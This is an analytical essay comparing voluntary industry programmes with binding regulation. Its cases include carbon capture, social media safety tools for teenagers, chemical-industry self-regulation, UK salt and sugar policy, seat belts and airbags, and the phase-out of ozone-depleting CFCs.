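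The state eventually issued a notice without a fine, Energy News Bulletin reported. Chevron promised to make up a shortfall of 5.2 million tonnes by buying offsets, which are credits from projects elsewhere that claim to have prevented or absorbed emissions. The regulator later proposed new wording for the condition, and the version in force since October 2022 requires Chevron to offset whatever it doesn't inject. By November 2024 Chevron had surrendered more than 10 million offsets, according to Chevron Australia's *Gorgon Gas Development and Jansz Feed Gas Pipeline EPR* (2024).

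Chevron therefore never had to choose between storing the carbon dioxide and stopping gas production. The duty still had some effect, because a purely voluntary project could have missed its target at no cost and without publishing a table of its shortfalls. The climate benefit depends on the quality of the offsets, which is much harder to check than a meter reading at a well.

The European Union's Net-Zero Industry Act, in force since June 2024, sets a target of 50 million tonnes of annual CO2 injection capacity by 2030, equal to nearly three-quarters of the world's current capture capacity. It divides the target among oil and gas producers in proportion to how much each produced in the EU from 2020 to 2023. In 2025 the European Commission assigned shares to 44 companies, which can build storage themselves, work together, or pay a specialist developer to do it.

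These companies now have to build storage, and announcements no longer count. A producer that had praised carbon capture to avoid costs must find a site, drill and report its progress. An empty storage site earns nothing, so a company that has paid for one gains when cement works and steel mills need it, and they will need it more if emitting carbon is expensive. The producer therefore has a new reason to favour a high carbon price, which it may previously have fought.

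The Act requires storage capacity but does not require anyone to fill it. It bases each company's duty on what the company extracts inside the EU, so a firm that sells imported gas there has no duty for that gas. As at Gorgon, much will depend on the penalties and on whether governments enforce them against companies that say the rock was unsuitable.

Some researchers, including the Oxford climate scientist Myles Allen, want a "carbon takeback obligation", under which producers and importers would have to store a rising share of the carbon dioxide their fuel emits when customers burn it. For a field whose customers emit 50 million tonnes, a 10 percent obligation would mean storing 5 million, more than Gorgon was meant to inject. At 100 percent, the producer would have to store all of it or stop selling. A company confident in capture could accept such a rule, since it would only have to do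 at full scale what it says the technology can do.

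## Social media literacy and parental tools: trials and usage data

Social media companies log which settings each user switches on and how long each session lasts, but outsiders seldom see those logs. Until recent lawsuits revealed some of them, most of what the public knew about the platforms' remedies came from school trials, surveys, and researchers' test accounts.

In 2017 Google launched Be Internet Awesome, a free set of lessons and online games for children aged about 8 to 12. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers teachers and parents similar material called Get Digital, and Facebook has shown its users tips for spotting false news. Besides these literacy programmes, the companies have added tools to their products. Some let parents link their account to a child's and limit the child's use. Others are meant for teenagers, such as Take a Break, a 2021 Instagram feature that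 suggests a pause after a long session.

In September 2024 Meta began moving all teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts. These accounts are private by default, limit who can send messages, show a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes a day, and mute notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Unlike the older tools, which helped only people who went looking for them, these settings apply until someone turns them off.

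Lawmakers were by then considering much stronger rules. In the US Congress, the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to prevent and reduce harms to minors caused by their design. California passed a design code for children's services in 2022 and restricted minors' personalised feeds in 2024. Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025, and California's legislature has been considering a similar limit. Families, school districts and state governments were also suing the companies, which could have to pay for harm even if no new law passed.

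The industry fought several of these measures. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, challenged both Californian laws, and courts have blocked parts of each, according to the California Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026). Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), by campaigners for the Kids Online Safety Act, says that Meta lobbied against the bill and announced Teen Accounts just before an important House hearing on it. The campaigners call the timing "almost certainly not coincidental". They may be right, but a group of states had sued Meta the year before, so the company may have been responding to the lawsuit as much as to Congress.

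### Be Internet Awesome in the classroom

Google's lessons are the best-tested of the school programmes. For a randomised trial in the 2018–19 school year, researchers wrote to about 5,000 American schools and 19 replied. They matched 18 of these in pairs and randomly chose one school in each pair to teach the five lessons while the other waited. After some schools withdrew and others had problems with their data, seven remained in each group. The results cover 1,072 pupils in grades 4 to 6, roughly 9 to 12 years old, who answered a survey before and after the lessons. Pupils who were taught the lessons took the second survey 6 to 12 weeks after the lessons ended.

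| What the survey asked about | Odds ratio, taught pupils against the rest | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "catfishing" (posing as someone else online) | 1.99 | Yes |
| Meaning of "digital footprint" | 2.09 | Yes |
| Signs that a website is safe | 2.07 | Yes |
| Knowing what to do if someone is mean online | 1.34 | Yes |
| Knowing what to do about something upsetting online | 1.54 | Yes |
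| Privacy habits, such as checking a new account's settings | | No |
| Asking a parent for help with an online problem | | No |
| Having harassed someone online in the past month | 1.96 | No (p = 0.078) |

If 40 in 100 pupils would have known the word "catfishing" without the lessons, an odds ratio of 1.99 means that about 57 in 100 knew it with them. That is a good result for five lessons. The pupils also felt more confident about handling trouble, but the survey detected no difference in their behaviour, and their scores on a scale of polite online behaviour showed no clear change.

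The taught pupils even reported harassing others more than the untaught pupils did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The taught pupils were older on average, and more of them had phones. Children who have just learned what counts as a hurtful message may also be more willing to admit sending one.

The trial was too small to rule out modest benefits. Only about half the pupils used social media, so few had privacy habits that could improve, and two of the comparison schools taught their own internet safety lessons. The researchers also didn't measure harm, such as how many pupils fell for a scam or were bullied. Still, the results resemble those of the gun lobby's Eddie Eagle lessons, where children don't apply what they learn in class when no adult is watching.

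### Tips and short videos

Adults have taken part in larger experiments, mostly on false news. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested tips closely modelled on those Facebook had shown to people in 14 countries. In survey experiments around elections in the United States and India, some respondents read the tips and everyone rated the accuracy of headlines. The researchers measured "discernment", the gap between the ratings people give to mainstream headlines and to false ones.

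Reading the tips widened the gap between people's trust in mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 percent in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5 percent among highly educated Indians who answered online. Trust in both kinds fell, but trust in false headlines fell further. The gap is a sensible measure because someone who stopped believing anything would score zero. The gain was still detectable several weeks later in the United States but not in India. In a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people use social media, the tips had no effect.

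Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), with Google's Jigsaw unit, tested short videos that explain manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The team then ran the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked 22,632 users a test question. Those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5 percent more often. The effect is small, but an advertisement costs very little to show and can reach millions of people.

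Both teams measured something close to knowledge. People scrolling through a feed aren't asked whether each item is true or which trick it uses, so a better survey score does not guarantee better habits.

Longer teaching seems to achieve more. Amar, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Sichart worked with a government agency in the Indian state of Bihar to give teenagers repeated classroom sessions over 14 weeks, in a randomised trial with about 13,500 students. The students became better at telling true information from false and relied less on unreliable sources. These gains held four months later, and the students' parents improved too. No platform ran the programme, and a course this long costs far more than a list of tips. The versions that companies can offer to everyone are cheaper and less effective.

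### How few families use parental controls

A parental control can only help a child whose parents turn it on. The California Assembly's paper collects the available figures:

| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| Parental monitoring on Discord and Snapchat | Fewer than 1% of minors |
| Supervision on Instagram, end of 2022 | Fewer than 10% of teen accounts |
| Screen-time controls on smartphones | 47% of parents |
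| Controls on desktop computers | 46% of parents |
| Controls on game consoles | 35% of parents |

The last three rows come from a survey of parents, who may overstate how closely they supervise their children, but the difference is large. A phone's settings cover everything on it, while a control built into an app covers only that app, and researchers have found that American teenagers use about 40 apps on average. Parents with more money and education are also more likely to manage it.

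Low use matters as much as bad design. Suppose a parental control halves a harm for every child whose parents use it. Total harm falls by 5 percent if 10 percent of families use it, and by half a percent if 1 percent do. If the same control were on by default and four in five families kept it on, total harm would fall by 40 percent.

It is also unclear how well the controls work for the families who do use them. A 2023 review by Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone found that most research measures parents' satisfaction. The one study that compared children's online experiences before and after controls were introduced found no effect. A YouTube spokesperson has defended the company's controls with the same kind of evidence, saying that 84 percent of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence. But those parents had chosen to use the tools, and the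 figure doesn't measure what their children saw.

Meta's own Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and parents with the University of Chicago, found no link between parental supervision and how attentive teenagers were to their own use, The American Bazaar reports. The study became public through testimony in a Los Angeles trial in February 2026, according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026). The survey can't establish that supervision fails, because parents often step in when a child already can't put the phone down, which would hide any benefit. But it gave Meta reason to doubt one of the remedies it was recommending to parents.

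Supervision also has drawbacks. In one study of app-store reviews, 76 percent of children gave parental control apps a single star, and some called the apps "stalking". Two in five British teenagers have taken steps to get around supervision. For a gay or transgender teenager who relies on support online, having a parent read the messages may be dangerous.

### Outside tests of the safety features

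In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, and researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university group, tested 47 of the 53 Instagram safety features on Meta's public list, and Fairplay published the results. They set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, supervising parents and adults who wanted to contact minors, then acted out situations in which each feature should work.

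The testers rated 30 features (64 percent) red, meaning unavailable or ineffective, and 9 (19 percent) yellow, meaning useful but with notable limitations. Only 8 (17 percent) worked as advertised. In one test, they sent a message from one teen account to another urging the recipient to commit suicide, and Instagram neither filtered it nor showed a warning.

Meta called the findings "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. It said the filter for offensive words covered only message requests, which come from people the user doesn't know. It also said teenagers in Teen Accounts had seen less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. If so, this would be the best evidence on harm so far, better than any from the school trials. But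 Meta has not even disclosed what percentage of parents use its controls, and outsiders can't check its other claims without its data.

The red group includes features that Meta had discontinued but still listed, which misleads parents but is different from a live feature that fails. The percentages also give every feature equal weight, although making every teenager's account private probably does more good than several minor filters combined.

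In 2026, the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, ran a second audit, which Duffy describes in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*. It tested whether 86 features on four platforms worked as described and whether a child could realistically find and use them. Only 35 passed both tests. Of the features tested, 73 percent failed on Snapchat, 66 percent on Instagram, 55 percent on YouTube and 50 percent on TikTok. The audit left out parental controls. The two universities had also housed the research group that worked on the 2025 test, so the audit is not a fully independent confirmation of that test's results.

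Companies objected that the testers had misunderstood the features or behaved unlike ordinary users. Snapchat's spokesperson said many findings came from deliberately getting around the protections. That is a weak defence for a product aimed at teenagers, many of whom also get around them. Other disputes were about what a feature is supposed to do. Instagram stops adults from starting a conversation with a teenager who doesn't follow them, but if the teenager writes first, the adult can reply without restriction. The researchers considered this a gap, while Meta said the teenager had shown they wanted to connect.

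### What Meta's records show about Take a Break

In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of designing Instagram and Facebook to addict children and of hiding the dangers. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, told the jury how many teenagers used the app's Take a Break reminder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports his answer as roughly two in a thousand weekly teenage users. An internal document put the figure at 1.8 percent at one point, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The two figures probably count different things, such as turning the reminder on and taking the break.

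Around the time of the launch, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had written in a blog post that more than 90 percent of the feature's users kept it on. Both figures can be true. If 1,800 of 100,000 teenagers switch the reminder on and 90 percent of them keep it, then 1,620 have it and 98,380 don't. A parent who read the blog post could easily have concluded that most teenagers were using the feature. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure. In the model by Maxwell and his colleagues, harm arises when the public overrates a remedy.

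Volichenko also testified that staff had proposed turning the reminder on for everyone, and that Meta refused because doing so would hurt its core metrics. He said there was a lot of fear that a safety feature users had to switch off would cause large declines. Managers would not have feared large declines if they had expected teenagers to ignore the reminder, so they evidently kept it off by default while believing that turning it on would reduce use.

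The testimony does not show that Meta launched the feature in 2021 expecting it to fail. Volichenko arrived later, and Mosseri said that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Meta's lawyers pointed out that even a fraction of a percent amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, according to Android Authority's *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (2026). Mosseri objected to judging Instagram by one of its many features, as the Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports. He also called the early figures "entirely moot" because Meta made the reminder a default for teenagers in late 2024. The states' lawyer replied that Meta did this only after the states had sued.

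The case settled before the jury could weigh any of this evidence, whereas a judge ruled on what the tobacco companies' files meant. The evidence also concerns only one company, so it doesn't show why Google wrote lessons for schools.

Under the settlement, which a judge approved in late August 2026, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and block the apps from midnight to 6 am. Only a parent can lift these limits, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, and a court order bars the company from making misleading claims about its safety features. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits, and the two-hour limit expires after five years, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives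 Families More Control*. New Mexico's attorney general, who is suing Meta separately, considers the terms weaker than those his state wants, Fortune (2026) reports.

Meta presents the terms as a new industry standard and has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Meta will hold back about $5.3 billion of the $18 billion it agreed to pay unless both rivals accept similar limits and pay matching sums. Persuading them would therefore cost Meta billions. Either the company cares a great deal about its rivals facing the same limits, or it doesn't expect them to agree.

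### Age checks in the app store

In the same statement, Meta calls for laws that would make app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. Apple and Google, which run the main stores, would bear most of the cost. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas passed one soon after.

Under the proposal, one age check at the app store could replace 40 separate ones for a teenager with 40 apps. Parents would have one place to refuse permission, and families would not have to give proof of age to dozens of companies. Apple has objected that a store would have to collect sensitive information from everyone, including people who only want a weather app.

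App store age checks would leave some gaps. Teenagers can open most social media sites in a web browser, which no app store controls. Young children who use a smartphone mostly borrow a parent's, and the store would treat that phone as an adult's. A store can also notify Instagram that a user is 15, but it can't control what Instagram then shows her. If lawmakers adopted store checks instead of design rules, they would not address the design of the apps themselves.

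This differs from the usual pre-emption strategy because Meta is asking for a binding law. The law would bind other companies more than Meta, which is closer to raising rivals' costs, although only one of the two app store owners, Google, also runs a large social video platform. Meta can also do some of the age checking itself, and the settlement requires it to improve its technology for finding teenagers who gave an adult birthday.

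So far, though, age checks have not crowded out other rules in California. The state passed its version in 2025, a year after its law on personalised feeds, and its legislature later considered an age limit of 16. The 2025 law requires operating systems and app stores to send each app a signal with the user's age group. It then treats the app's developer as knowing the user's age, so developers can't claim they didn't know a user was a child. A law drafted like this adds to Meta's responsibilities, so its wording matters more than Meta's support for the general idea.

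### The case for literacy

Supporters of literacy programmes can argue that the programmes help whatever the law is. Courts have blocked parts of California's rules, other countries have different rules, and protections for minors end at 18. The pupils who learned what catfishing is will still know it as adults.

Some users also get around restrictions. Sign-ups for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 1,400 percent within hours of new age checks under Britain's Online Safety Act and 1,150 percent after a law in Florida. Those figures come largely from companies that sell these services, and many of the new customers were probably adults who didn't want to show identification. But some Australian teenagers have moved to exempt platforms with fewer safety controls, where their own habits of caution may be their only remaining protection.

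Design rules can't replace users' judgement either. A default setting can stop a stranger from writing to a child, but if the child writes first, someone has to notice that the friendly reply is odd. The need for judgement is even clearer with false news, because American law protects most false statements and a free society would not want an official to remove every misleading headline. Teaching people to read sceptically is one of the few remedies that don't require anyone to decide what others may say.

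Lawmakers don't have to choose between literacy lessons and design rules. The lessons become a way to pre-empt regulation when a company offers them in place of a design rule, as Chater and Loewenstein fear with individual fixes generally. Meta lists the National PTA, the main American association of parents and teachers, and a media-literacy association among its partners. These groups give its programmes credibility, much as the garden clubs did for the packaging companies, but their support for teaching children is no evidence that they oppose regulation. The states that sued Meta want both lessons and rules. Meta must now apply time limits, and part of the settlement money may go to digital-literacy counsellors, according to MTSU's First Amendment news site.

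## Industry programmes compared with binding rules

Meta must now follow court-enforced time limits, and in a few years its auditor's reports may show whether teenagers fare better than they did under the company's optional settings. Researchers can already make that kind of comparison in older industries, because some companies joined a voluntary programme while others stayed out, or because a government taxed one product and only set a target for another.

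### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could suffer for the failures of a careless one. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

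Members adopted six codes that listed more than 100 management practices but set no results to achieve. The pollution code asked for continuing reductions in waste without naming an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

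King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register to which American factories must report releases of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of the same size and type.

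The firms that joined the programme were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they polluted more than was typical for firms of their type. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared firms only with themselves, before and after they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few firms had changed status, which limited the test. Neither analysis found any benefit from joining.

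Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted the attention of campaigners and investors to the firms outside it. Members could also cite their membership after an accident, which may have reduced the pressure on them to improve.

### Selection bias

Comparisons like this one are open to selection bias, because firms choose whether to join a programme and those that join may differ from those that don't. Suppose a programme has no effect. If it attracts companies that were about to replace old equipment, their emissions might fall by 30 percent while everyone else's fall by 10 percent, and the programme will seem to have cut emissions by 20 percentage points. If it attracts companies whose processes are hard to clean up, their emissions might fall by 5 percent while everyone else's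 fall by 15 percent, and the programme will seem to have done harm.

Either mistake was possible with Responsible Care, since a dirty plant may have cheap improvements left to make or may be dirty because improvement is difficult.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove the bias by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once, so a plant can become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would also make its plant in Louisiana a member. Plants like the one in Louisiana make a fairer test. The method assumes that a company's plants don't share cleaner technology, since otherwise the pressure in New Jersey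 would also reduce pollution in Louisiana.

On this basis, members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled more than three years of that decline. The earlier draft, which measured pollution per employee, found no improvement on average and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in some of its analyses. The size of the harm depends on the method, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but neither version of the paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

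A related error is to ignore what would have happened anyway. In the 1990s the US government's 33/50 programme asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Innes and Sam recount that one study credited the programme with significant reductions, but a later one argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. They put the cost of accidents to the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Companies probably had good reason to follow the advice on preventing accidents, even though nobody enforced it, because an explosion destroys their own property and injures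 their own workers, while most of the damage from legal emissions falls on other people.

### What outside certification changed

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, rewrote the programme in the early 2000s. The programme's defenders told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members also had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a government report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

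Later studies don't support this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies corrected for selection bias.

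One reason may be that auditors can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution, with trained staff and written goals, without confirming that pollution has fallen. Certification may also have had less effect on accidents if the original programme had already prevented some.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) lists nearly 1,200 audited sites and a 45 percent fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. It also lists a 2 percent rise in hazardous air pollutants, which the association presents alongside a 14 percent rise in the number of sites reporting them. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell whether members did better than the rest of the industry.

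### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government invited companies to sign pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said that this Public Health Responsibility Deal would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By 2015, 776 organisations had joined.

Companies dominated the groups that wrote the pledges. Sixteen of the 21 members of the main steering group came from industry, as did 11 of the 15 members of the alcohol group. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to the industry's conflicts of interest, the weak measures and the lack of a clear plan for dealing with companies that broke their pledges.

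The government did not fund a control group, and nobody had taken measurements before the Deal began, so its evaluators could not directly compare health with and without it. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, instead assessed whether the kinds of measures companies pledged were effective, and whether companies would have taken them anyway. Most pledges offered the public information, which earlier research had found to have little effect. The food pledges left out price changes and limits on marketing, which are better supported by evidence.

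England's Public Health Responsibility Deal had probably prompted only 26 percent of the actions that companies reported on food, 15 percent on exercise, 11 percent on alcohol and 7 percent on health at work. One business participant said that 99 percent of pledges "will be what people are doing, anyway". Companies mostly told researchers that they had joined for their reputation or their commitments to social responsibility, and fewer mentioned heading off regulation.

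Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, measured salt intake from urine samples, which are much more reliable than asking people what they eat. From 2003 to 2010, daily intake fell each year by 0.20 grams among men and 0.12 grams among women. After the Deal began, the yearly falls shrank to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. Laverty and colleagues estimate that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2018.

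These estimates assume that salt would have kept falling at the old rate, which is doubtful because manufacturers tend to start by removing the salt that nobody will miss. The result is still interesting because the scheme that the Deal replaced was also voluntary but involved more independent scrutiny, while the Deal gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that the 2012 salt pledge had 78 participants and that a number of large companies stayed out.

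### Sugar in food and sugar in drinks

Britain then ran a voluntary sugar programme alongside a sugar tax. In 2016 the government asked food companies to cut the sugar in ten kinds of food by 20 percent by 2020. It also announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, to begin in April 2018. Makers would pay 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on drinks with at least 8 grams. A company could avoid the levy by cutting the sugar in its drink to below 5 grams.

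The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) reports what happened to average sugar content, giving more weight to products that sold more:

| Products | Rule | Target | Change in average sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks | Levy | No target | down 46%, 2015–2020 |
| All ten kinds of food | Voluntary | down 20% | down 3.5%, 2015–2020 |
| Breakfast cereals | Voluntary | down 20% | down 14.9%, 2015–2020 |
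| Chocolate | Voluntary | down 20% | down 0.9%, 2015–2020 |
| Milk-based drinks | Voluntary | down 20% by 2021 | down 29.7%, 2017–2020 |
| Blended juices | Voluntary | down 5% by 2021 | down 2.8%, 2017–2020 |

The total sugar sold matters more for health than the average sugar content. The average household bought 37 percent less sugar in soft drinks covered by the levy, even though it bought 16 percent more of those drinks. The total sugar sold in the ten kinds of food rose by 7 percent, partly because people ate more at home during the first months of the pandemic.

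The gap between 46 percent and 3.5 percent exaggerates what the levy achieved. A drinks maker can replace sugar with a sweetener, but sugar makes up much of the bulk of a chocolate bar, so a recipe without it needs another ingredient to replace that bulk. Sugar in cereals and yogurts, which are easier to change, fell by about 14 percent without any tax. Companies chose their own pace for both, and even these easier foods fell short of the voluntary target of 20 percent.

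Milk-based drinks are the better comparison, because their makers could use sweeteners too. They were exempt from the levy yet beat their voluntary target. *PHE sugar reduction results announced*, by the British food campaign alliance Sustain, points out that people had long expected the levy to be extended to milk drinks next, which may have encouraged their makers to act. If so, the levy influenced companies that did not yet pay it. The government has since decided to bring milk-based drinks into the levy from 2028.

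The fall in the average sugar content of soft drinks has lasted. Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction* puts it at 47.4 percent between 2015 and 2024. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates that the original levy cut the calories each person bought by 18 a day, but that the latest changes will cut only another 0.3, partly because there is less sugar left to remove. German soft-drink makers had made voluntary commitments until October 2026, when Germany approved a draft levy with rates that also rise with sugar content, as Henry (2026) reports in *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks*.

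### Seat belts and airbags

American carmakers spent much of the 1970s and 1980s fighting a rule requiring airbags or other restraints that work without any action by the passenger. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified the cancellation. In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic restraints from the 1987 model year, but said the government would drop the requirement if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

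The carmakers responded with a well-funded campaign for state seat belt laws. This was a very clear case of pre-emption, since the government had put in writing both the stricter alternative and the condition for avoiding it. The industry's remedy was still a good one. Belt use rose from about 14 percent in the early 1980s to about 50 percent by 1990, and is now around 90 percent.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45 percent. An airbag cuts it by about 14 percent for someone without a belt and 11 percent for someone wearing one. If 100 people would die in crashes with neither, about 94 would die if 14 percent of people wore belts. If 49 percent wore them, 78 would die, fewer than the 86 who would die if every car had airbags and nobody wore a belt. With airbags in every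 car and 49 percent of people wearing belts, 68 would die. The real gain from belt laws was somewhat smaller, because reckless drivers are the least likely to wear belts.

The public got both state seat-belt laws and airbags, which was the best outcome for it. Many of the state laws fell short of the federal criteria, for example because their fines were too low, and some legislators deliberately kept them that way to avoid losing the airbags. The requirement for automatic restraints therefore stood when the deadline passed. Carmakers first met it largely with automatic belts, then moved to airbags, which Congress made compulsory for all new cars by the 1998 model year.

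Under Dole's bargain, unlike the Responsibility Deal, the strict rule would take effect unless the carmakers delivered a specific result by a set date, so partial success did not exempt them.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in most refrigerators and many spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science for more than a decade and helped organise the industry's opposition to regulation. It began looking for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1981, when new rules no longer looked likely.

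In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A lawsuit by environmentalists was also pushing the American government towards regulation, and American producers feared rules that would not bind their European rivals. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits and resumed its research. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In March 1988, shortly after DuPont's chairman had told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning, and the company promised to stop making CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty into a full phase-out, which rich countries completed by 1996.

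DuPont had a commercial reason to want a binding rule. Its substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained on sale. A ban would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont was ahead of many competitors in developing them. Its interest aligned with the public's, as in Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

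Some of the substitutes damage ozone slightly, and others are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down as well. A company that proposes a replacement for its own product has less reason than anyone else to look for the replacement's faults.

### The conditions that made the difference

| Case | Credible threat of a stricter rule | Outside measurement | Penalty for falling short | Result |
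|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Weak | Partial: plants reported their own emissions to a government register | None | Members no cleaner than others |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | Weak | The same reports, plus outside audits of management systems | Little | No detectable change |
| Responsibility Deal | Weak | Little | None | Mostly things already under way |
| Sugar in food | Weak | Yes | None | 3.5% cut against a goal of 20% |
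| Sugar in milk drinks | Strong | Yes | A likely levy | 29.7% cut against a goal of 20% |
| Belt laws | Strong | Yes, by roadside counts | The restraint rule | Belt use more than tripled |
| CFCs | Strong | Yes, in trade data and the air | Trade bans under the treaty | Phase-out |

The clearest difference between the programmes that succeeded and those that failed is whether the industry faced a threat of law. Maxwell and his colleagues' model predicts this, since a firm that expects no law has no reason to offer a substitute for one. DuPont's research budget is the best example, because it shrank and grew with the prospect of regulation while the chemistry stayed the same. The threat must also continue after the industry has made its promises. Britain's tobacco companies kept voluntary agreements in place for about two decades, partly because ministers did not want to legislate.

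Outside measurement matters less by itself than I expected. Chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to a public register, and the government tracked the sugar in the foods its programme covered, yet neither industry's programme did well. Measurement did expose the failures. King and Lenox note that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible, and a programme there could fail for decades without anyone being able to prove it. Measurement can also reveal cheating under a binding rule. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

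Penalties stop firms from gaining an advantage by ignoring standards that their competitors follow. Knai and colleagues found that some food companies preferred regulation because competitors who ignored the Deal benefited. Some manufacturers in Britain still favour regulation. In September 2026 the drinks maker Carlsberg Britvic and the food company Danone backed calls for compulsory reporting on the healthiness of what companies sell, according to FoodNavigator's *Carlsberg Britvic and Danone spearhead calls for mandatory health reporting in UK* (2026).

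A remedy also has to act on the source of the harm. Removing sugar from a drink helps everyone who buys it, whereas a leaflet helps only the people who read it and change their habits. While soda taxes were under discussion around 2010, Coca-Cola paid to refurbish basketball courts and PepsiCo sponsored advertisements urging parents to be active (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns*, 2012). Those projects could have succeeded completely without reducing the sugar in any bottle. Seat belts also depend on the user, but they physically prevent the injury, and it took a law to get most people to wear them.

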